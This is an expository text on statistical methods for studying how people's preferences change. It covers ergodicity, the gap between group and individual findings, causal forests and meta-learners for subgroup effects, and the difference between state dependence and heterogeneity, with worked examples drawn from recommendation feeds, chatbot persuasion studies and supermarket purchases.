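A survey taken on one day compares different people, but questions about influence are usually about the same person at different times. Suppose three users rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly they prefer watching videos to other pastimes.

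| User | Usual hours a day | Score on a usual day | Score on a day with one extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 1 | 40 | 38 |
| Femi | 3 | 50 | 48 |
| Gus | 5 | 60 | 58 |

Users who watch more have higher scores, by 5 points for each extra hour, but any one user's score is 2 points lower for each extra hour he watches. Both patterns make sense, because keen viewers watch more and a long session leaves anyone a little tired of videos. Someone who had only the survey would predict that Gus's score drops from 60 to 50 on a day when he watches for three hours instead of his usual five, but it rises to 64.

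We could safely apply the survey's results to Gus if the process were ergodic, meaning that following any one person for long enough gives the same averages, spreads and correlations as looking at everybody once. For this to hold, everyone must follow the same pattern around the same long-run average (homogeneity), and the pattern must not change over time (stationarity). *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* uses smoking to show how strict these conditions are. If 20% of a population smoke and smoking is ergodic, everyone must be a smoker for 20% of their life.

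Eve, Femi and Gus respond identically to an extra hour, but their usual scores differ, which is enough to violate homogeneity. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give a similar example in which a drink lowers everyone's anxiety by the same amount, yet people who drink more are more anxious. They add that a process of development cannot be ergodic, because the person's average changes. The same must be true of lasting preference change. If an app has permanently altered what someone wants, that person's average score differs before and after the change, so stationarity fails.

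Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared group and individual correlations in six datasets. They calculated each individual correlation from one person's data over many occasions, and each group correlation from everyone's data on one occasion. Five datasets contained repeated ratings of mood or symptoms, and one contained heart measurements. The average group and individual correlations agreed in four of nine comparisons. For depressed mood and worry, the group correlation averaged 0.71, while individual correlations averaged 0.40 and ranged from −0.11 to 0.89.

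Across all nine comparisons, correlations varied two to four times as much from person to person as from one group snapshot to another. This ratio depends on the size of the study, because in a larger one the snapshots would resemble each other more closely while the people would differ as much as before. The spread between people is better evidence. For the correlation between mood and worry, its standard deviation was 0.22, whereas chance alone would produce about 0.07 with 130 independent answers per person. Fisher and colleagues also found that averages matched for 14 of 15 variables, but this was almost inevitable because adding up a grid by rows or by columns gives the same total.

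More recently, *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) found that some associations across children reversed within the same child. The study analysed brain scans of over 4,000 children who had to press a button quickly but hold back whenever a stop signal appeared. Children who stopped faster had more activity in many brain regions, but when a child stopped more slowly than usual, activity in several of those regions went up. Mistry and colleagues had to infer the stopping time on each trial with a statistical model, which may introduce some error, but the reaction times they observed directly also gave opposite results in several areas. When they divided the children by how they adjusted their expectation of a stop signal, the two groups had opposite associations in half of the brain networks.

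Neither test measured preferences. Intentions are somewhat closer to preferences, and *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which about 50% to 71% of the variance in people's intentions to exercise was within persons. A person's intention on a given day therefore differed from their own usual level at least as much as people's usual levels differed from each other.

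Fisher and colleagues are too strict in writing that group findings apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* (2019), reply that group and individual findings can agree once an investigator has allowed for how people differ or change. In the example of the three viewers, subtracting each person's usual hours and usual score leaves the same 2-point drop per hour for everyone, and a comparison between people then gives the right answer. Adolf and Fried also note that randomisation lets an investigator interpret a treatment effect as the effect on the average person, provided that the effect is stable over time.

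Sometimes the group and individual levels agree without any adjustment. Taller people tend to be heavier, and a child who grows taller gets heavier too, as *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* notes. In one of Fisher and colleagues' datasets, the correlation between good and bad mood was −0.50 for groups and −0.58 for individuals. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* predicts disagreement where two activities draw on the same limited resource. People with a lot of free time may both read more and watch more than others, but each hour they spend watching is an hour not spent reading. An investigator with repeated measurements can check whether the levels agree. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) describes a statistic for this, the ergodicity information index, which measures how much information is lost when one between-person pattern represents everyone.

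### The average curve and the typical person

Following people over time does not help much if the investigator plots only their average. Suppose 100 people all score 0 for some preference, and each day one of them switches to 100 and stays there. The average rises by one point a day and reaches 50 on day 50, although nobody has ever scored 50. An investigator who saw only the average could easily conclude that the typical person's preference grew gradually, when each person who changed did so in a single day.

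A smooth average curve can't rule out abrupt changes in individuals. Suppose 100 people start at 0 and follow the mere-exposure rule, with a fraction of 0.01 and content at 100. Each person moves up gradually and reaches 50 after 69 days. If instead each person who has not yet flipped to 100 has a 1% chance of doing so each day, the expected average is the same as in the gradual case on every day. The difference matters for interventions. A warning on day 69 would reach 100 half-persuaded people in the gradual case, but in the abrupt case it would come too late for about 50 people and in time for the rest.

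*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues, 2020) plots the weekly symptoms of 267 people who were depressed at the start of a three-year study. Most people's symptoms fluctuated substantially, and the average trajectory seemed to fit very few individuals.

A group's average can also change over time because people drop out of the group being measured. Suppose 20 of 100 users have a 50% chance each month of adopting a new preference, and the other 80 will never adopt it. In the first month about 10 of the 100 change, or 10%. In the second month about 5 of the remaining 90 do, or 5.6%, and in the third about 2.9%. The rate falls because the most easily influenced users have already changed, although nobody has become more resistant. Economists call a related mistake spurious state dependence. Lerman describes a case from Facebook in which the average time spent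 on each post rose as a session went on, although users sped up when sessions of equal length were compared. The average rose because quick readers left early and slower readers remained.

Average ratings of several options can mislead in the same way. Suppose one user rates chess videos 10, football 5 and cooking 0, and another rates cooking 10, chess 4 and football 0. The averages are 7 for chess, 5 for cooking and 2.5 for football, but neither user ranks them in that order. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) found that some published claims in experimental psychology, which combined several group-level results, described only a small minority of the participants. In their simulations, such a set of results could appear even when no participant fitted all of them.

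The simplest remedy is to plot the individual curves and count how many people show the pattern. In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, Speelman and McGann (2020) recommend such counts and show why with four invented sets of test scores. In each set, 50 people take a test twice, the mean improvement is 57.36 points, and the result is highly significant. Everybody improves in one set, but six people get worse in another. These counts record before-and-after changes, which are not the same as individual effects.

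## Estimating effects in subgroups

Counts of who improved and who got worse do not show what would have happened without the treatment. To find out whom a system affects, an investigator can run an experiment and compare its two arms within groups of similar people. The earlier example had only two groups, adults and minors, but a platform may know hundreds of things about each user, which define more groups than anyone could list. It is difficult to search through them without mistaking chance differences for real ones.

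### What a subgroup effect is

In the notation introduced earlier, the subgroup effect for people with measured characteristics $x$ is

$$t(x) = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X = x] = m_1(x) - m_0(x)$$

which is their mean outcome with the system minus their mean outcome without it. A randomised experiment identifies this effect, because chance alone decides who gets the system within the group as well as overall.

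The subgroup effect is still an average, and people with the same $x$ can respond differently. Suppose a new feed raises the preference for short videos by 12 points in one of every ten 15-year-olds who use an app for three hours a day, and does nothing to the other nine. The subgroup effect is 1.2 points, which is nobody's individual effect. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, show what this means for prediction. If $D$ is a person's individual effect and $\hat t$ is an investigator's guess at it, the expected squared error has two parts:

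$$E[(D - \hat t)^2 \mid x] = E[(D - t(x))^2 \mid x] + E[(t(x) - \hat t)^2]$$

More data or a better method can shrink the last term but not the one before it, which does not depend on the guess. In the example, that term equals 12.96, so even an investigator who knows $t(x)$ exactly would have a typical error of 3.6 points. To reduce that error, the investigator would have to measure something else about the 15-year-olds.

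The subgroup effect is therefore the best available guess at an individual effect, and often a poor one. Some of the literature obscures this. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, follow a common medical usage in calling $t(x)$ the "individualized treatment effect", although it is the same number for everyone with the same characteristics. The share of people harmed within such a group stays uncertain too, within the bounds from *What's the Harm?*

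### Comparisons fixed in advance

The simplest method is to choose a few groups before seeing any outcomes, estimate the effect in each, and subtract one effect from another. A common mistake is to skip the subtraction and ask only whether each effect is statistically significant. Say a feed shifts teenagers by 3 points and adults by 2, each with a standard error of 1.4. The teenagers' effect is significant and the adults' isn't, but the difference between them is 1 point with a standard error of 2, which is no evidence that teenagers respond more.

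A regression can estimate the difference directly by means of an interaction term, the product of the treatment and a characteristic:

$$Y = a + bW + cX + dWX + \text{error}$$

Here $W$ is 1 for people who got the system and 0 for the rest. If $X$ is 1 for minors and 0 for adults, $b$ is the effect on adults, $b + d$ is the effect on minors, and $d$ is the difference. If $X$ is age in years, $d$ is how much the effect changes with each year of age, and the equation assumes that this change is the same at every age.

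That assumption can hide a pattern. In *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, Athey and Wager (2019) analysed data modelled on an American experiment that taught high-school students that intelligence can develop and measured the effect on their school achievement. Researchers had predicted either that the lesson would help less in schools with better past results, or that it would help most in schools with middling results. A straight-line interaction could confirm the first prediction but would probably miss a peak in the middle, so Athey and Wager also divided the schools into three groups and compared them.

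Whether an effect differs between subgroups can also depend on the scale. If a feed raises the share of people with some preference from 10% to 15% among adults and from 40% to 45% among minors, the effect is 5 percentage points in both groups, but the proportional increase is 50% for adults and 12.5% for minors. Percentage points are better for working out how many people a system changes.

Subgroup comparisons are common. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) found that 76 of 189 experiments published in leading economics journals included at least one. Medical journals and the US drug regulator require investigators to register their groups beforehand. Chernozhukov and colleagues accept the reason for this rule, but argue that researchers who analyze only registered groups miss much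 of what a large dataset could reveal.

An experiment on voting supports them. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, 38,218 people received a letter that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records and promised an update after the election. Their turnout was 8.1 percentage points higher than that of 191,243 people who received no letter. The original investigators used simple linear models and found no evidence that the effect varied. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed the data with a more flexible method and found that the effect did vary, and that it was apparently negative for a small number of people who had voted only once in the five earlier elections. Some recipients had complained to election officials. The outcome was a behaviour rather than a preference. With so many separate estimates, a few negative ones could also be due to chance.

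### Causal forests

A causal forest is a widely used method for finding subgroups that were not specified in advance. It adapts the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For example, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used a causal forest to look for characteristics that predict how far a chatbot moves people's beliefs.

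In the version that Athey and Wager describe, the software first predicts each person's outcome from their characteristics, ignoring whether they got the system. It also predicts each person's chance of getting the system, which is 50% in a simple experiment. Both predictions come from trees grown without that person's data. The software then subtracts the predicted outcome from the person's actual outcome, and the predicted chance of getting the system from whether they actually got it (1 or 0).

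The subtraction removes much of the ordinary variation between people. Where people chose whether to use the system, it also removes bias due to the measured characteristics. Athey and Wager show this with 1,000 simulated cases in which the treatment had no effect, but some people were more likely to receive it. The estimated effect was 0.125 ± 0.151 when the analysis used the predicted chances of treatment. It was 0.220 ± 0.142 without them, which would have looked like a real effect.

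The software then grows trees. It takes a random part of the data and looks for the question, such as "under 18?", that best separates people with different effects. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, give a simple score for a split into groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people:

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{(n_1 + n_2)^2}\,(\hat t_1 - \hat t_2)^2$$

In the adults-and-minors example, a tenth of users are minors and the effects differ by 20 percentage points, so splitting by age scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 20², or 36. If splitting by type of phone divided users into equal halves whose effects differed by 3 points, it would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 3², or 2.25. The software would therefore split by age first, then look for further splits within each age group until the groups became too small. Each final group is called a leaf.

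To estimate the effect for someone with characteristics $x$, the software counts how often each participant shares a leaf with such a person across all the trees. The more often, the larger that participant's weight $\alpha_i(x)$. The estimate is

$$\hat t(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,(Y_i - \hat y_i)(W_i - \hat e_i)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,(W_i - \hat e_i)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted outcome and $\hat e_i$ the predicted chance of getting the system. Suppose only four participants resemble a certain 15-year-old, with equal weights and a 50% chance of treatment. Two of them got the system and scored 3 points and 1 point more than predicted. The other two did not get it, and both scored 2 points less than predicted. The formula then gives an effect of 4 points, the same as subtracting the second pair's average of −2 from the first pair's average of 2.

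### Choosing groups and measuring them on the same data

Sorting people by estimated effect exaggerates how much effects vary. Suppose a system affects nobody, and an investigator estimates its effect in 50 groups, with a standard error of 2.5 points for each group. By chance alone, the ten groups with the highest estimates will average about 3.4 points and the ten with the lowest about −3.4. If the investigator repeats the study with new people from the same groups, both averages should be close to zero.

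The problem remains even when the groups really differ. If the true effects in the 50 groups vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top ten estimates will average about 3.7 points, but the true effects in those ten groups will average only about 0.5.

At every split in a tree, the software also tries many questions and keeps the one with the largest apparent difference. The usual remedy is called honesty. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) defines a tree as honest if it uses each person's outcome either to choose the splits or to estimate the effects within the leaves, but not both. Although each tree uses only half of the data to estimate effects, a person whose outcome helps choose the splits in one tree can help estimate effects in another.

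Honesty leaves fewer people for choosing splits, so the software more often misses the split that matters. Hou and Fernández-Loría compared forests with and without honesty on about 7,000 partly simulated datasets in which they knew the true subgroup effects. To be equally accurate, honest forests needed up to 27% more data where effects varied strongly, but about 7% less where the variation was hardest to detect. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) leaves honesty out of its main simulations, partly because honesty requires large samples.

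Studies of persuasion and preference change are probably among the hard cases, because effects are small and answers are noisy. This favours honest estimation, though Hou and Fernández-Loría add that a causal forest may not be worth using at all when the signal is this weak. They also recommend using honest forests for confidence intervals and tests, where an exaggerated effect does the most harm.

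### Meta-learners

Many researchers instead use a meta-learner, a method for turning any ordinary prediction program into an estimator of subgroup effects. The table describes four meta-learners.

| Method | How it estimates the subgroup effect | When it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner | Fits a single model with the treatment as one more characteristic, then compares its predictions with and without the treatment | The effect is zero for most people | The model may ignore the treatment, which pulls estimates towards zero |
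| T-learner | Fits one model to each arm and subtracts their predictions | Effects are complicated and the arms have little in common | Errors in either model look like differences in the effect |
| X-learner | Fills in each person's missing outcome with a prediction, then models the resulting differences | One arm is much larger, or the effect follows a simpler pattern than the outcome | Usually less accurate than the S-learner when there is no effect |
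| R-learner | Subtracts predicted outcomes and treatment chances, as a causal forest does, then fits a model to the remainders | The effect follows a simpler pattern than the outcome | Needs good predictions at the start |

Künzel and colleagues explain the T-learner's weakness with an example in which the treatment adds exactly 1 to everybody's outcome. Many people are untreated, so an investigator can fit a detailed curve with several jumps to their outcomes. Only ten people got the treatment, which is enough data to fit only a straight line. Subtracting the curve from the line gives an estimated effect that jumps, although the true effect is the same for everyone.

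The X-learner avoids most of this. Suppose a treated 15-year-old scores 60, and the model of untreated people predicts 52 for someone with the same characteristics. The software records an effect of 8. It repeats this for every treated person and fits a simple model to the recorded effects. It then does the same for untreated people, subtracting each person's actual score from the score that the model of treated people predicts. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two effect models, with more weight on the one whose effects were calculated from predictions based on more data.

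In simulations by Künzel and colleagues, no method was always best, but the X-learner was never the worst. They recommend it unless there is good reason to think that the effect is mostly zero. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) also identifies the X-learner and R-learner as strong choices, based on several earlier simulation studies. If a system changes only a few people's preferences, its effect is mostly zero, which would favour the S-learner. But the S-learner pulls estimates towards zero, so it risks missing the few people who were affected.

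### Checking the estimates on held-out data

All of these methods give different estimates for different people even when the true effect is constant. To check the estimates, the investigator fits the model to some of the participants and tests it on the rest.

A calibration test asks whether people with higher predicted effects really have higher effects. Athey and Wager fit the following regression, where $\hat t_i$ is the predicted effect for person $i$ and $\bar t$ is the average prediction:

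$$Y_i - \hat y_i = \beta_1\,\bar t\,(W_i - \hat e_i) + \beta_2\,(\hat t_i - \bar t)(W_i - \hat e_i) + \text{error}$$

If $\beta_1$ is 1, the predictions are right on average. If $\beta_2$ is also 1, people whose predicted effects differ by 1 point also differ by 1 point in their actual effects, on average. A $\beta_2$ of 0.5 would mean the predictions are twice as spread out as they should be, and a $\beta_2$ of zero would mean the differences between them are noise.

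In the data on 10,391 students, $\beta_1$ was 1.01 and $\beta_2$ was 0.32 (standard error 0.31). The forest estimated the average effect well, but it did not clearly detect any variation in the effect, and it probably exaggerated any variation that existed.

The students came from 76 schools. When Athey and Wager trained a forest that ignored the schools, the calibration test seemed to show clear variation in the effects, and the variance of the estimated effects was nearly six times as large as with a forest that accounted for the schools. When they tested forests that ignored the schools on schools left out of training, they found almost no evidence of variation. The lesson had worked unusually well in some schools for reasons that no measured characteristic explained, and the forest had fitted those schools. The same could happen with friends on a social platform or children in one classroom,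 so an investigator should hold out whole clusters of people.

Other experiments have passed the test. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* randomly divides borrowers into a training set and a test set, and easily rejects a constant effect. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) studies messages promoting water and energy conservation, and its coefficients were all close to 1. Its outcome was the change in people's intention to conserve, which is closer to a preference than most measures are.

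Sorted groups are easier to interpret than a regression coefficient. Chernozhukov and colleagues train a model on half of the participants, use it to predict effects for the other half, and sort those people into, say, five groups from the lowest prediction to the highest. They then estimate each group's average effect by comparing its treated and untreated members. These estimates are trustworthy even if the model is poor, though the five effects will then look alike. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the effects may not even increase from the lowest group to the highest. The investigator can also compare the characteristics of the top and bottom groups to learn who seems most affected.

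A single division into halves might give a favorable result by luck, or because the investigator chose it for that result. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over many random divisions, report the median result, and adjust its stated confidence level.

Averaging within sorted groups can dilute a rare effect. In the running example, 20 of 1,000 users shift by 12 points. Even if the ranking were perfect, those 20 would be in a top fifth of 200 people, whose average effect would be only 1.2 points.

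Ranking measures summarise how well a model orders people. The c-for-benefit, for example, pairs treated and untreated people who have similar predicted benefits, and uses the difference in their outcomes as the pair's observed benefit. It then compares two pairs at a time to check whether the one with the higher predicted benefit also has the higher observed benefit. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

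Chen and colleagues applied this and other checks to 17 methods, using two trials of aspirin after a stroke with about 40,000 patients in all. They held out a third of one trial's patients and trained the methods on the rest. The table gives some of the scores for both groups.

| Method | c-for-benefit, training data | c-for-benefit, held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| T-learner with random forests | 0.972 | 0.491 |
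| X-learner with random forests | 0.890 | 0.496 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 |
| T-learner with logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 |

The T-learner with random forests had the best training score but did worse than chance on new patients. A second measure compared each method with assuming the average effect for everybody. On held-out data, 14 of the 16 methods with a score did worse than that assumption. Many of the models accurately predicted which patients would die or need care, so a model can predict outcomes well and still be useless for predicting effects.

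Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods are not ready for decisions about individual patients. That seems right for the stroke data, but we can't tell from the trials why the methods failed. If aspirin helps nearly everyone equally, or if its effect depends on something the trials did not record, no method could have scored much above 0.5. In simulations of 20,000 patients whose treatment effects did vary, logistic regression recovered the effects when the model matched how the data were generated, while the causal forest did poorly.

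### How many people it takes

Suppose an experiment estimates an average effect with standard error $s$. Half of the participants give a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The difference between two halves combines two such errors, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{(\sqrt{2}\,s)^2 + (\sqrt{2}\,s)^2} = 2s$$

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of the sample therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect if the difference is as large as that effect, and 16 times as many if it is half as large. For example, an experiment needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 50,000 to have the same chance of detecting that the effect differs by 0.05 standard deviations between men and women.

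Effects in small groups are even harder to estimate. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the sample, the standard error of its effect is about $s/\sqrt{p}$, where $s$ is the standard error for the full sample. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the main comparison covered 2,566 people and had a standard error of 0.018 standard deviations on a scale of attitudes to an economic policy. The table shows what that implies for smaller groups. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected.

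| Share of the sample | People | Standard error | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,566 | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1,283 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 257 | 0.057 | 0.16 |
| 2% | 51 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

These figures are rather optimistic. Comparing only the final answers of 2,566 people would give a standard error of about 0.04, so the analysis must have gained a lot of precision from other information, presumably people's earlier answers. An experiment without such information would be about half as precise.

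The twenty users in the running example are also 2% of the total, and each shifts by 0.6 standard deviations. If a recorded characteristic identified exactly such people, an experiment of this size would easily detect their shift, at nearly five standard errors. If the characteristic identified 10% of the sample, only a fifth of whom were affected, the group's average effect would be 0.12, or about two standard errors, and the experiment would miss it almost half the time. With no relevant characteristic, the investigator would see only the overall average of 0.012, which is smaller than its standard error.

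The cheapest solution is usually to recruit more people from the subgroup. To measure the effect in a group that makes up 2% of the population as precisely as this experiment measured its average effect, an investigator would need 2,566 members of that group. A random sample would need about 128,000 people to include that many.

### Testing many groups

If the system affects nobody, an investigator who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level still has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. This makes false alarms rare, but an effect in a small group must then be larger to be detected.

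It can be unclear how many tests a correction should count. In the student data, the effect varied with how many of a school's students already believed that intelligence is fixed, with a p-value of 0.0035. That result would remain significant after a correction for 14 tests, but not after one for all 28 variables that Athey and Wager gave to the forest. They still take it seriously because it was one of only two differences that the researchers had said in advance they would look for. But when they put all the school characteristics into one regression, the p-value rose to 0.095.

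Statistically significant estimates also tend to exaggerate the true effect. With a standard error of 0.13, as for the 51 people above, only estimates beyond about 0.25 in either direction are significant. If the true effect is 0.1, every significant positive estimate is at least two and a half times the true effect. A striking result in a tiny subgroup is therefore best treated as a reason for another experiment.

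Holding out data makes it easier to combine a wide search for subgroup effects with a strict test. The investigator can search freely in one half of the sample and then run a single test on the other half. The drawback is that the search and the test each use only half of the people.

### Unmeasured traits and missing people

None of these methods can detect a difference that depends on a trait nobody recorded. If the twenty affected users are those who recently lost a friend, and the loss is unrelated to anything in the data, every group a forest can form will have about the same average effect, as the age groups did earlier. The calibration test will therefore find no variation.

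A separate problem is estimating effects for people who are absent from the sample. Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters, and Costello and colleagues studied American adults, so neither experiment has data on 13-year-olds. The software will still produce an estimate for them. A tree whose youngest leaf is "under 25" will assign a 13-year-old the effect for young adults, while a regression with an age interaction will extend its straight line to age 13. Both estimates depend on an assumption about children that the data cannot test.

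A group's absence from the data is sometimes less obvious. The student data are modeled on a study that invited 139 schools, of which 76 took part, and students at the other schools may respond differently. People who found an app upsetting may have deleted it before an experiment on its current users began. A group can also be in the experiment but all in one arm. For instance, if a company gives every new user the new feed, there are no new users without it to compare them with.

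### Grouping people by what they did later

An estimate of a system's effect on its heavy users can be badly biased if the investigator defines heavy users by what people did after the system began to affect them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* describes an experiment in which 981 people used different versions of a chatbot for four weeks. It reports no significant effect of the assigned version on outcomes such as loneliness, but people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Random assignment can't separate these explanations, because participants were assigned a version but chose how much to use it.

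Comparing heavy users in one arm with heavy users in the other can also give a wrong estimate. Suppose each arm of an experiment has 500 keen viewers, who score 70 for their preference for videos, and 500 casual viewers, who score 30. The new feed changes nobody's preference, but it keeps people on the app longer, so half of the casual viewers who get it become heavy users.

| | Old feed | New feed |
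|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 500 keen; mean score 70 | 500 keen and 250 casual; mean score 56.7 |
| Light users | 500 casual; mean score 30 | 250 casual; mean score 30 |
| Everyone | Mean score 50 | Mean score 50 |

Among heavy users, the new feed seems to lower the preference by 13 points, even though it has no effect on anyone's preference. The difference appears because the feed changed who became a heavy user, so the heavy users with the new feed are different kinds of people from those without it. In other cases, this change in group membership can hide a real effect or reverse its sign.

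Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping people using information from before the treatment, such as their hours of use in the previous month. Velez and colleagues grouped participants by predicted exposure to persuasion. To make the predictions, they replayed each participant's conversations from before the experimental period to a chatbot with the persuasive instruction and counted how often it would have brought up the policy. During the experiment, the third with the highest predicted exposure had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third. The predictions were far from perfect, but within each third, the people in the two arms were comparable. Velez and colleagues also grouped people by their conversations during the treatment, but warned against interpreting those results as causal.

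Researchers can also estimate an effect on people who were actually exposed while keeping everyone in their randomly assigned group, rather than sorting them by later behaviour. Suppose that assigning people to a persuasive chatbot moves their average attitude by 1 point and raises the share who ever encounter its arguments by 50 percentage points. If the assignment influences people only through those arguments, and doesn't keep anyone from encountering them, the average effect on people who encountered them because of the assignment is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2 points. This estimate applies only to those people, and it is still an average over them.

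## Estimating how one person's preferences change

To find out whether one person changed, an investigator has to follow them over time, for example through a record of the videos they chose each week. Such records are plentiful but easy to misread. Someone who watched chess last week is usually more likely than other people to watch it this week. Watching chess may have made them like it more. Economists call this state dependence, a real effect of past choices or experiences on present preferences. Or they may have liked chess all along, in which case the pattern comes from heterogeneity, the lasting differences between people.

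### Four kinds of urn

In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, the economist Heckman (1981) explains the distinction with imaginary urns. Each person owns an urn of red and black balls, and in every period draws one ball and puts it back. A red ball means the person does something, such as watching a chess video. The table shows Heckman's four versions of the urn scheme.

| Urns at the start | After each draw | Do past choices predict later ones? | Do past choices affect later ones? |
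|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Nothing changes | No | No |
| Different | Nothing changes | Yes | No |
| Identical | A red draw adds more red balls | Yes | Yes |
| Identical | Random balls replace some of the contents, whatever the draw | Yes, but less as time passes | No |

Past choices help to predict later ones in three of the versions, but they influence later choices only in the version where drawing a red ball adds more red balls. The version with random replacements, which is easy to overlook, describes tastes that change for reasons unrelated to the person's own choices, as when a friend teaches someone chess. Because these tastes change over time, a recent choice predicts the next one better than an old choice does.

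Heckman studied the employment of married women. Among women past their childbearing years, having worked before made them more likely to work now, even after he allowed for very general differences between them. The effect was weak among younger women. Methods that controlled poorly for these differences greatly exaggerated the effect. Employment is not a preference, and a change in preferences is only one of the reasons Heckman gives for such an effect. Another is that experience can raise a woman's wages.

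### The same record from different causes

Suppose 500 fans of some kind of video, X, choose it with probability 0.9 each week, 500 other users choose it with probability 0.1, and nobody's preferences change. Over two weeks, the 1,000 users will divide roughly as follows.

| | X in week 2 | Not X in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X in week 1 | 410 (405 fans, 5 others) | 90 (45 fans, 45 others) |
| Not X in week 1 | 90 (45 fans, 45 others) | 410 (5 fans, 405 others) |

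Of the 500 people who chose X in the first week, 82% chose it again in the second, compared with 18% of the 500 who had not chosen it. An investigator who pooled everyone's data might conclude that choosing X once raises the chance of choosing it again by 64 percentage points, but the true effect is zero for every user.

Heckman's remedy is to give each person their own constant in the regression, which accounts for how often they usually choose X. The investigator then compares a fan's weeks only with that fan's other weeks, and finds that the fan chooses X 90% of the time whether or not they chose it the week before.

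This works well for long records but not for short ones. Suppose a user chooses at random and happens to choose X in two weeks out of four. For each X week, only one of the other three is also an X week. So after choosing X, the user chooses X again a third of the time and something else two-thirds of the time, as if choosing X made them less likely to choose it again. With 25 X weeks out of 50, the figures are 49% and 51%, and the error almost disappears.

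An investigator can also mistake real change for a lasting difference. Suppose all 1,000 users begin with a 50% chance of choosing X. The app's first video is X for half of them, which permanently raises their chance to 90%, and something else for the other half, which permanently lowers it to 10%. If the investigator's records begin a week later, they will contain the same 82% and 18% as before. A model with a constant for each person will fit these records perfectly and wrongly indicate that the app changed nobody's preferences.

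Even a complete record of choices may not show whether past choices changed people's preferences or their preferences differed from the start. Suppose each person has an urn with one red and one black ball, and after every draw puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour (Heckman's version adds balls only after a red draw). Each person's share of red balls gradually approaches a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. In a second population, each person's share never changes, and the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100% from the start. Every possible sequence of draws has exactly the same probability in both populations, so no amount of data on choices could distinguish them. An experimenter could distinguish them by making some randomly chosen people draw red the first time. Their later draws would be red more often in the population with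 state dependence and unchanged in the other.

### Evidence from shoppers

Much of the evidence on state dependence comes from supermarket purchases, because researchers have long records of them and discounts give households an outside reason to switch brands. *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2009) studied 429 households that bought margarine and 355 that bought orange juice. If a household switches to a discounted brand and keeps buying it after the price goes back up, the first purchase itself seems to have affected its later choices.

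Earlier studies had found such inertia, but they assumed that tastes follow a bell curve, which can make inertia appear where there is none. If some households love a brand and the rest dislike it, the distribution of tastes has two peaks. A single bell curve centred between them makes households look more alike than they are, and inertia then appears to explain why some always buy the brand and others never do. Dubé and colleagues instead used a mixture of several bell curves, which can take almost any shape. Tastes for one margarine brand did have two peaks, but including inertia still made the model fit much better for both products.

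They also shuffled the order of each household's purchases. In the example of the fans, shuffling would not change the 82% and 18%, because the pattern does not depend on order. In the real data, including inertia in the model no longer improved the fit after shuffling, so order did matter. Drifting tastes could also make order matter, but then switching to a brand because of a discount should not make later purchases of that brand more likely. For orange juice, loyalty was about as strong after discounted purchases as after others, and for margarine it was only slightly weaker.

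A later study of a stronger push to switch brands reached a different conclusion. Before a hurricane people stock up on bottled water, some brands probably sell out, and shoppers take whatever is left. Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, followed 2,201 households affected by hurricanes in the United States. The share of brands that were new to the household rose from 20% to 30% around the storm. Immediately afterwards, households returned to their earlier buying habits, and the effect of the forced switch was indistinguishable from zero. Yet when they applied the usual kind of model to bottled water, using price changes, Levine and Seiler found clear state dependence.

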